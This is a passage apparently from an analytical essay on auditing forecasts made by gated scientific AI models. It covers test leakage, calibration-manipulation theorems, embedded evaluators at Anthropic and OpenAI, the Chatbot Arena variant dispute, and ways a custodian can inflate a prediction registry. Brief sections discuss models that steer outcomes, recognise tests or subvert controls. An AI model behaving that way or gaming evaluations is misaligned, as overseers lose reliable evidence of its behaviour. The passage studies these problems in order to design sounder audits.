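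OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind with 57 past scores from human experts. It reports that the model's "best-of-ten" submissions ranked above the 95th percentile at prediction and around the 84th at design, so at most two of the expert scores were higher at prediction and about nine were higher at design.

OpenAI does not explain how it picked the best of the ten submissions. The comparison may be fair if the model chose one without seeing the true results, but if somebody chose the one with the highest score, ten attempts are a large advantage. The best of ten submissions from randomly chosen experts would land, on average, around the 91st percentile. The model's advantage is likely smaller, because ten submissions from one model probably resemble each other more than ten experts' would. The rank of a typical single submission would have been more informative.

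Dyno supplied the sequences, and OpenAI ran the model and reported the result. The announcement gives only the percentiles, so outsiders can't rescore the submissions. They also can't tell whether OpenAI tried similar tasks with other partners and left out any disappointing results. Like the Labwork Bench score, the percentiles don't show whether GPT-Rosalind's stated probabilities are reliable.

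Dyno's staff could look up the unpublished results, and someone who knew them could still choose a favourable set of sequences or give a hint. The results also become harder to keep secret as more people work on the task. If Anthropic did use the same task, 57 people and two AI companies have now worked on it. The design half is a partial exception, because a new sequence has no result until somebody makes and measures it. OpenAI does not say whether Dyno did this or estimated the function by computer.

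### How answers leak

Published results are harder to keep from the model. Testers usually rely on its training cutoff, the date when its developer says its training data ends, but that date can be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the model answered that there was no public record of one. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date. This may have been a guess, since in October newspapers had already discussed a visit. The paper treats a model's release date as the only strict limit on what it can have learned in training.

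By that standard SciPredict is not safe either. Its published examples include papers that appeared between May and October 2025, and the version of GPT-5.2 it tested dates from December. The low scores suggest that this did little harm, because a model that remembered the papers would have got more than a quarter of the answers right. Leaks push scores up, so a bad result on a leaky test is easier to believe than a good one. The problem is bigger for future tests, because Sehwag and colleagues released the questions and answers, and newer models may have trained on them.

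One remedy is to keep replacing the questions. *singularity gate*, a little-known project that tests models on science questions, asks each new model about dated world events to find out when its training data actually ends. It then retires the questions that the training may have covered and adds later ones. Only the custodian or an approved user can probe a restricted model this way.

Search tools can also leak answers to the model. Turning them off prevents this, but it changes the product being tested, because a working scientist would leave them on. The usual compromise is to limit searches to pages from before a certain date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found a page, supposedly from January 2024, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan"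 limited to the time before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

Murphy made one of the more careful attempts to control this. The test used 400 forecasting questions from October and November 2025 and four defences:

- a date filter on the search engine;
- a language model that removed search results containing later information;
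- data tools that returned nothing after the forecast date;
- a block on the websites that would settle the questions.

A second language model then audited the search results that had passed, and it flagged 1.5% of them as containing later information.

That figure is a share of search results, and the share of affected forecasts could be much higher. If leaks were spread randomly across results, a forecast that drew on 20 results would have a 26% chance of including at least one flagged result. But later information does not necessarily reveal the answer. Murphy warns that leaks can still occur despite stated cutoffs and date filters.

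A small leak matters more when the test is meant to detect a small difference. Murphy's system scored 2.4 points higher on the Brier Index than its closest rival with forecasts for both dates. The index is a rescaled Brier score on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The rival's forecasts came from a public leaderboard whose entrants forecast events before they happen, but Murphy ran the new system afterwards, so even a slight leak could account for part of a gap that small. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* argues that readers cannot rule out that leaks have inflated the published scores of AI forecasters, though it acknowledges that it has no proof of this.

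Leaks are a particular problem for calibration tests because they affect the most confident predictions. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to each of 50 outcomes that it has to predict, and 40 of them happen. The observed frequency is 80%, so the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Now add 50 questions whose answers have leaked. The model assigns 95% to those outcomes too, and all of them happen. The total is now 90 out of 100, so the measured overconfidence falls to 5 points.

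### Questions written after the result

Even if no answer leaks, the person who writes a question usually knows its answer, and sometimes the question's presence in the test gives the answer away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* uses the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster tested in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because a "yes" could not have settled yet. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had settled early in this way and needed no forecasting.

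The same problem can arise with scientific questions. Four years into a ten-year trial, the question of whether it will stop early for safety reasons can have been settled only if the answer is yes. The paper's remedy is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test, which for this trial means waiting the full ten years.

Questions that people or programs write from news reports have a different weakness, because the reports mostly cover things that happened. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts. Many of the questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Scientific papers probably have a similar slant, since experiments that show no effect are less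 likely to become papers.

Some of SciPredict's questions contain clues too. In one, researchers fire lasers at a copper foil, and the question mentions that they smoothed the beams to produce uniform shocks. Three of the four options begin by stating that the shocks were highly planar, so a reader who knows no plasma physics can discard the fourth.

Selecting questions can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments, a model gives each a 70% chance of success, and 70 succeed, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If someone who wants a balanced test then picks 25 successes and 25 failures, the model looks 20 percentage points overconfident on those 50 questions. A question writer who favors surprising results will make almost any well-calibrated predictor look overconfident. Sehwag and colleagues wanted questions hard enough to separate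 good models from weak ones, so some of the models' overconfidence may come from this selection. Selection can't explain why the experts' ratings tracked their accuracy on the same questions.

### Using the same test repeatedly

Running a test once shows a developer how good the model is. But a developer who runs it after every change and keeps the changes that raise the score is partly fitting the model to the test, even without intending to cheat.

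With 405 questions and a true accuracy of 20%, luck typically moves a score by about two percentage points in either direction. Suppose a custodian tests 20 versions of a model, all with this true accuracy, and publishes only the best score. If the versions' errors were independent, the published score would average nearly 24%. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would usually be smaller, but an outsider who sees only the published score can't tell how many versions the custodian tested.

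### Secret results held by a third party

Defenders of retrospective tests can answer many of these objections well by having someone else hold the results. An independent laboratory could keep a store of unpublished measurements, send the custodian only the questions, and score the predictions itself. The model could not have trained on the results, a search would not find them, and the custodian would not choose the questions. Scale Labs already does something similar for some of its rankings. It keeps certain datasets private and features a model only if its developer is encountering the questions for the first time.

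The rule about first encounters is essential for a gated model. The model runs on the custodian's computers, so the custodian can read every question. The custodian's staff could work out the answers by hand, or train the next version on similar problems. Each set of questions is therefore safe to use only once, and at SciPredict's prices a new set of 405 would cost another $336,000. It would be much cheaper to ask one standard question about everything a laboratory measures, such as whether each protein in a batch binds more tightly than a fixed threshold. Including the whole batch would also prevent anyone from picking the surprising cases. The laboratory could hash and timestamp its answers before sending the questions, so that it could not change them later to help or hurt the model.

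Making the stored results representative is harder. Companies keep some results private because they are valuable and others because the experiment failed, and neither kind necessarily resembles what users will ask about. Published work may also come close to giving the answer. In SciPredict, an expert asked to predict a ratio measured in collisions of gold nuclei answered 0.4, citing a value from an earlier phase of the same experiment. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. Using earlier results this way is reasonable, but a test full of such questions would mostly measure knowledge of the literature. A model could do well on it and still predict poorly when an experiment has no close precedent.

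The public would also have to trust whoever holds the results. A laboratory that hopes for the custodian's business has a reason to help the custodian, and a single employee could pass on the answers without leaving any public trace. A hash would not reveal the leak. The holder can reduce the risk by letting few people see the results and by using them soon after the measurements. Sending out the questions before the laboratory runs the experiment would be safest, but that would make the test prospective and bring back the wait that retrospective tests were meant to avoid.

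## The case for examiners with access to the model

With both registries and retrospective tests, auditors judge a predictor by its answers. Some people who want a check on restricted models think that even an honest record of answers isn't enough to certify a predictor, so outsiders have to examine the model itself. An examiner could read the model's reasoning and look at how the custodian trained it. Part of the argument comes from a branch of game theory about telling experts from charlatans.

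### Passing a calibration test in ignorance

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. The other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half of the days when the second forecaster says 50%, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones.

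The second forecaster was lucky that 50% was the right frequency. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that an ignorant forecaster doesn't need this luck. They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of outcomes and the forecaster picks a method. If the method involves no chance, Nature can always win, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who randomises can win on any sequence, bringing the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, provided that the game lasts long enough and they see each outcome before making the next forecast.

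A simplified version shows how this works. The forecaster may say only 25% or 75%, and passes if it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days, give or take a small error. The forecaster keeps two tallies:

- the excess, which is the number of rainy 25% days minus half of all 25% days;
- the shortfall, which is half of all 75% days minus the number of rainy ones.

If the shortfall is zero or less, the forecaster gives 75%. If the shortfall is above zero and the excess is zero or less, the forecaster gives 25%. If both are above zero, the forecaster gives 25% with probability shortfall ÷ (shortfall + excess), and otherwise 75%.

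On the alternating sequence the shortfall never rises above zero, so the forecaster says 75% every day and passes. The random choice handles harder sequences. Rain adds half a point to the excess after a 25% forecast and subtracts half a point from the shortfall after a 75% forecast, and a dry day does the opposite. The odds of the random choice are set so that these two effects, each weighted by the size of its tally, cancel on average whether or not it rains. The sum of the squared tallies, counting negative ones as zero, therefore grows by at most 0.25 a day on average, and after *T* days the expected value of each tally is at most √*T*/2. After 10,000 days that limit is 50 points, or 0.5% of the number of days, and the percentage keeps shrinking. A finer set of permitted forecasts needs more tallies, but it lets a forecaster who knows just as little pass a strict calibration test.

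Making the test more elaborate doesn't necessarily help. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) defines a test as any rule that assigns a pass or a fail to a sequence of forecasts and outcomes. The main condition is that a forecaster who states the true probabilities must pass with some high probability, such as 95%. Sandroni proved that for any such test that gives a result in finite time, a forecaster can produce forecasts that pass with the same high probability, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

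The proof uses the minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew which random process Nature was using could pass by stating the true probabilities, so the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of Nature's. By the theorem, it makes no difference who moves first, so some random mixture of forecasting methods must do just as well for a forecaster who doesn't know Nature's strategy. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends Foster and Vohra's result to countably infinitely many calibration tests at once. These can include every test that a computer could run, although no computer could then carry out the forecasting method.

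### Scores and rivals

These theorems do not apply to a well-designed registry, because it does not meet their conditions. Foster and Vohra's forecaster needs feedback after every forecast, and a custodian who seals 500 predictions in one batch gets none between them. Without feedback, no set of numbers, even one chosen at random, will be calibrated both if nearly all the experiments succeed and if nearly all fail. A custodian who knows only the base rate from earlier work could still state it 500 times, but would score nothing for discrimination.

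Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, because it distinguishes between the two forecasters of the alternating weather. A fixed pass mark, such as a Brier score below 0.15, also falls outside Sandroni's theorem, because it can fail a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. Someone who correctly gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25 and fails. A laboratory can probably accept this, since a predictor that answers 50% to everything is of little use to it, even when those answers are correct.

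A custodian might object that this is unfair in a field full of chance, and ask to compare the model's score with the score its own probabilities imply. If the probabilities are right, the expected Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who reports the true probabilities can pass this test, so it is again open to manipulation, and very easy to manipulate. A forecaster who always says 50% has an implied score of 0.25 and gets exactly 0.25 whatever happens.

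Foster and Hart also show that anyone can correct a forecaster's calibration without knowing the subject. The method replaces each new forecast with how often it rained after the same forecast in the past. If it has rained after only 40% of the 70% forecasts so far, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. Over time, this removes the calibration error from the Brier score and keeps all of the discrimination, on any sequence of outcomes. Using this method is legitimate and helps the custodian's users. But low calibration error in a long record may then reflect the custodian's corrections, and only the discrimination has to come from the model.

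Another solution is to compare forecasters with each other. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) consider two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. Their test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and picks the one with the larger product, which is equivalent to comparing log scores. If one gives 90% to what happens on ten days running and the other gives 50%, the first product is about 360 times the second. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that such a test can identify the informed forecaster to any desired precision in a fixed time, without prior knowledge of the truth. The uninformed forecaster can compete only by staying close to the true probabilities on nearly every question, and then picking the wrong forecaster hardly matters. However, the test also picks a winner when neither forecaster is informed.

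Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, sort questions by what all the forecasters said about them. Take the cases in which one gave 40% and another 30%. The observed frequency cannot match both, so if such cases keep coming, at least one of the two fails. The forecasters announce their probabilities at the same time, within fixed intervals, and see past outcomes and each other's past forecasts. Under these conditions:

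- An expert who states the true probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the others do.
- When such an expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails with probability 1, except when the true process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense.
- When nobody is informed, a stricter version of the test prevents two forecasters from passing together, except on a similarly small set of outcomes. They must not coordinate their random choices, and the stricter version can fail some true experts.

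These results concern endless sequences. Finite versions exist, but no single number of forecasts is guaranteed to be enough.

In a registry, the specialists and the open model that supply the baselines can serve as the rivals. If the gated model predicts better than they do, it probably has information they lack. It could still be badly overconfident, and in frontier biology there may be no rival informed enough to show this.

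The cheating forecaster in Sandroni's theorem may also be impractical. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a fast test and a random process for which an ignorant forecaster can fool the test only if it can solve computationally hard problems. Some tests also resist manipulation if the theories under test are narrow enough. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, ask the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. For theories that data can eventually pin down, such as standard statistical models, an informed expert passes this test and an ignorant one cannot manipulate it. In a registry, a custodian might commit to predicting the success rate of an assay's next thousand runs to within two percentage points after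 seeing 200 results.

The same literature contains one good argument for access. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, report that there are tests ignorant forecasters cannot pass, but that these tests need predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. An auditor would have to know, for example, what chance the model would give the fourth protein if the first three failed to bind. A sequence of ten yes-or-no experiments has 1,023 such forecasts, one for each possible history of earlier results, and a sequence of thirty has more than a billion. A registry normally records only the forecasts for the history that occurred. An examiner with access can query the model for the others, after using the weight hash to confirm that it has not changed.

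### Errors that an average hides

A second argument for access is that a predictor that knows a great deal can score well even if its answers depend on the effects they would have. Bengio and colleagues designed LawZero's Scientist AI to be honest, which they define by reference to a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from some starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. An honest predictor approximates this posterior, and its answers do not depend on their effects.

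In one of their examples, a quantity moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, and any predictor that stays within it is calibrated. A predictor that forecasts 75% whenever the quantity is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above will push the quantity towards 10. Its expected Brier score is about 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 of a predictor that always forecasts 50% and lets the quantity drift. This steering would not appear in a sealed record, because a forecast that nobody sees cannot affect the quantity.

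LawZero wants to use consequence-invariance to prevent steering. This means that nothing in training may favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause. In the example, a predictor with the formal version of this property cannot push the quantity towards 10 from both sides, though it could still push it towards zero, because the example is symmetrical around zero. But Bengio and colleagues accept that consequence-invariant training is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", meaning from questions and answers alone. They think developers could build the property into the training objective, but somebody would have to read the objective and the training code to confirm that a developer had done so.

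Bengio and colleagues' case for accuracy also leaves room for errors that a registry could miss. They assume that, with enough training, the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it meets in deployment, so the share of those questions with more than a small gap between the two shrinks to zero. Unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 95% where the posterior is below 90%, therefore becomes rare. But this result only concerns the share of questions, so after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on unusual ones. Bengio and colleagues compare this to an established theory that fails when an experiment tests it under new conditions. A registry could miss these errors because unusual questions seldom appear in it.

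Rare errors also barely change an average score. Suppose one question in a thousand bears on safety, and on each of these the predictor gives a probability of 1% when the correct probability is 30%. This adds 0.084 to the expected Brier score on the safety questions but less than 0.0001 to the overall score. That overall change is far too small to notice in a record of ordinary size.

LawZero's safety argument is about errors of this kind, when they are numerous and all point the same way. In one illustration, a Scientist AI screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of possible predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The actual theorem does not assume independence. It sorts possible predictors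 into bands with about the same training loss, a measure of their overall error, and gives a limit:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny and *C* modest. The theorem needs these further assumptions because a dangerous predictor and a harmless one can have the same average loss even though their errors fall in different places.

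Examiners can't settle the matter either. Neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from independent random starting points and having people search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, without an absolute guarantee. The search would also require many training runs, so permission to query one finished model would not be nearly enough.

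Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a broader case for this deeper access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model miss risks that arise while the company is developing it or using it internally, and risks that depend on the company's procedures. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Registry questions would be easy to recognise because each comes with a settlement rule and a deadline, so a good record on them might not carry over to questions that users ask in their own words. An examiner could compare the model's performance on both kinds of question.

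### Examiners inside the companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit examiners. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

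Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So it shows this information to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. A custodian of a gated biology model could do the same for the same reasons.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, describes a six-week project starting in early December and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models, read the models'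 raw reasoning and review selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its report, apart from the redactions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These disclosures are valuable because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

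Critics had expected more from the programme after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think it falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

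### Access without outcomes, and outcomes without access

Even employee-like access depends on the company's goodwill. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to the company and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. These ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong, but they matter because outsiders have to rely on its judgment where they cannot see the evidence. With a registry, outsiders can recompute the scores themselves, and existing predictions remain if the custodian ends the examiners' access.

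The most serious limitation is that examiners can't measure calibration without outcomes, however long they question the model. They can still check consistency. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether a predictor's answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated, whether they respect contradiction and entailment, and whether they distinguish "X is true" from "someone claimed X". Failures would be informative, but a model that gives every protein a 60% chance of binding and a 40% chance of not binding is consistent even if only 10% of the proteins bind.

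In the current programmes, Transluce is reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception and manipulation, and Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Neither describes a plan to check the probabilities that a scientific model gives.

Examiners and a registry would be more useful together. Examiners could look for topics on which a model seems overconfident, write questions about experiments nobody has done yet, and have the custodian seal the model's answers. This would take the choice of questions away from the custodian and test the examiners' suspicions. Examiners could also use clusters of confident but wrong predictions in the registry to decide which of the model's reasoning to read. And they could see which answers the custodian withholds as too dangerous to release.

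Registered predictions also help make up for the examiners' short period of access. Six weeks is too short for most biology experiments to produce a result, but examiners could leave behind a few hundred sealed answers to their own questions. Anyone could score those answers years later, whether or not the custodian ever let the examiners back in.

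## How a custodian can flatter the record

In a registry, the custodian under audit runs the model, seals the answers and later opens them. Hashes stop it from altering a prediction, but it can still make its record look better than it should. Versions of most of the methods below have appeared in drug trials, in a chatbot ranking and on a forecasting website, often with no proof that anyone meant to deceive.

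### Sealing many records and showing one

Ten yes-or-no experiments can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A custodian could seal and timestamp all 1,024 possible lists of guesses, then open only the one that matches the results. Its hash matches and its timestamp is genuine, although the custodian knew nothing about the experiments.

A custodian whose model has some skill needs far fewer lists. Suppose the model's preferred answer is right 80% of the time, independently for each experiment. The list of its ten preferred answers will be perfect 11% of the time. If the custodian also seals the ten lists that reverse one answer, the chance that one of the lists is perfect rises to 38%. Adding the 45 lists that reverse two answers brings the total to 56 lists and the chance to 68%.

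A custodian can't fake a perfect record this way with longer lists, since a hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible outcomes. But the custodian can still fake a good one. Among 1,024 lists of a hundred answers chosen by coin toss, the best would get about 66 right.

A custodian can also flatter the record without fraud by reporting only the best of several versions of a model, as can happen on a retrospective test. Suppose ten versions are equally accurate, and luck shifts their scores independently along a bell curve. The best score will then overstate that version's accuracy by about 1.54 standard errors on average, where the standard error is the typical size of the shift. The chance that all ten scores fall below a given level is the chance for one score raised to the tenth power, and the average of the resulting distribution is 1.54. On 200 questions with a true accuracy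 of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, so the best of ten versions would look about 5 points better than it is.

| Equally good runs | Average advantage of the best, in standard errors | Its apparent accuracy if the truth is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.0% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 76.1% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 77.3% |

If the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.75 instead of being independent, the advantage halves.

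It is easy to stop a custodian from testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Before the first question, the custodian names one model and one numbered series of entries in one log, and predictions sealed elsewhere don't count. A custodian can still enter ten versions, but it has to publish all ten scores.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

AI companies have already had this argument over Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that scores models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants there without having to publish the results. It reports 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The paper discloses that several of its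 authors work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

To see what a company could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper still gives the increase as 100 points from only ten variants.

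Arena first answered that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* reports Arena's denial that developers choose the best score to disclose. The software developer Simon Willison thought this missed the point, because a company can test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest, while the other scores stay hidden.

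In a longer reply, Arena objected that the simulation's results depend on a spread between variants that the researchers picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new users vote. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many variants as the site can accommodate. Arena attributed the difference between the identical copies to ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap.

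Arena is right about the noise, and a company exploits that noise when it keeps the better of two scores. If the published margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. A company that may keep the higher score therefore gains about 6 points on average without improving its model. Real differences between variants may explain part of the gap between the two sides' larger estimates. The simulation allows for these differences, while Arena regards finding a better variant as a legitimate use of the site.

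The most useful part of Arena's reply is about votes cast after a company has picked its variant. The luck that got the variant picked doesn't affect those votes. A registry can apply the same principle by letting a custodian test as many versions as it likes before registering one, then scoring that version only on questions drawn after registration.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If they release one, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can pause or stop it. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Fresh questions correct the winner's score but don't show the public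 how many versions failed. A custodian whose rehearsals all go badly may also never register any predictions.

### Four altered records that look alike

Suppose a custodian seals 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 80 of them come true, so the model is overconfident by ten percentage points. The custodian has at least four ways to make the model look calibrated.

| What the custodian does | Predictions counted | Came true | Observed frequency | Brier score |
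|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.17 |
| Hides 11 misses | 89 | 80 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Adds 100 sure things, also at 90% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Abstains on the 40 hardest questions | 60 | 54 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Records 10 misses as successes | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.09 |

The abstention row assumes that 54 of the 60 easier predictions came true, but only 26 of the 40 harder ones. The Brier score falls by almost half in all four altered records, and a reader given only the last two columns could not tell those records apart.

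### Misses that nobody reveals

If the size of a batch of sealed predictions is published, readers can see that 11 are missing. But those predictions may stay missing, as the results of many clinical trials have. In the United States, many sponsors must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of finishing a trial. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered by this requirement had no results there.

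On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. According to the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, a sponsor that ignores a preliminary notice may face a formal notice, a fine or both. Formal notices are rare enough to make the news. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reports that the latest went to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

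European sponsors have done worse under a law that came into force in 2022. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published nothing of substance for the other 98. The researchers also found 47 supposed results documents that left out a main outcome, the number of participants or both, and apparently nobody had checked their contents.

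The regulators replied in EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) that they were sending more reminders, improving their monitoring and planning to publish counts of reported trials by the end of the year. Member states are responsible for supervising the trials. We can't tell from these figures how many sponsors were hiding unfavorable results and how many had neglected the paperwork, but patients and doctors lack the results either way.

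No law would enforce a registry of AI predictions, so it needs a rule that works without an enforcer. The simplest is to give the worst possible score to every entry the custodian has not opened by its deadline. Under the Brier score, an unopened entry would score 1, while a disclosed miss at 90% confidence scores 0.81. Hiding the 11 misses would then worsen the custodian's score from 0.17 to 0.19. For the calibration figures, an auditor can count unopened entries as misses at the highest confidence, which in this example brings the observed frequency back to 80%.

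The log score has no worst value, so a registry that used it could accept only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%. It could then give an unopened entry a penalty of 6.9, the same as for giving a 0.1% probability to an event that happens.

This rule is harsh on a custodian that loses a random number or finds that an entry has become too dangerous to publish. For dangerous entries, a vetted examiner could open the file privately and publish only the probability and the outcome. Readers would have to trust the examiner about those entries, so the registry should include a count of them.

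### Choosing afterwards what counts

A custodian that opens the whole record can still pick the measure, subject area or period that looks best. Trial registries try to prevent this by having researchers name their main outcomes in advance. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested how well that worked. It covered every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, and compared the outcomes each trial reported with those in its protocol or registry entry.

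Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. The reports correctly gave 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. The researchers counted any change of plan as correct if the report disclosed it. They did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better. An earlier review they cite, which drew on eight studies of this question, found that switching favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials.

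All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that these trials broke. Registration had made the switching easy to prove, but when Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, the journals published only 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received.

Registration may still have changed what researchers could claim. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

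Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to choose a main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials might have reported a success, not far below the old rate of 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim to have shown that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had taken a more direct part in running its trials. Registration and publication date coincide exactly in their sample, so the data cannot separate their effects. The 12 trials are still good evidence that the opportunity for selection was large, whatever share of the fall selection explains.

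A prediction registry can do better than the journals by calculating the agreed scores itself and publishing them, whether or not the custodian likes them. Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours to check a trial because the outcomes were scattered through tables and prose. If entries have fixed fields, a program can score them in seconds. The custodian could still publish other analyses, labelled as later additions.

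Changing a registered test openly is better than changing it silently. PRML's developer, Öztürk, moved the deadline for the project's own test of demand from 1 December to 1 February 2027 and changed the criteria for success. The project's Manifund page now carries a correction saying so. Under COMPare's rules this would count as correct reporting, though a reader may still give less weight to a test whose terms changed. The same page cites a count by Evaluation Cards, a project whose descriptions of AI benchmarks include a field for preregistration. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks counted.

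### Easy questions

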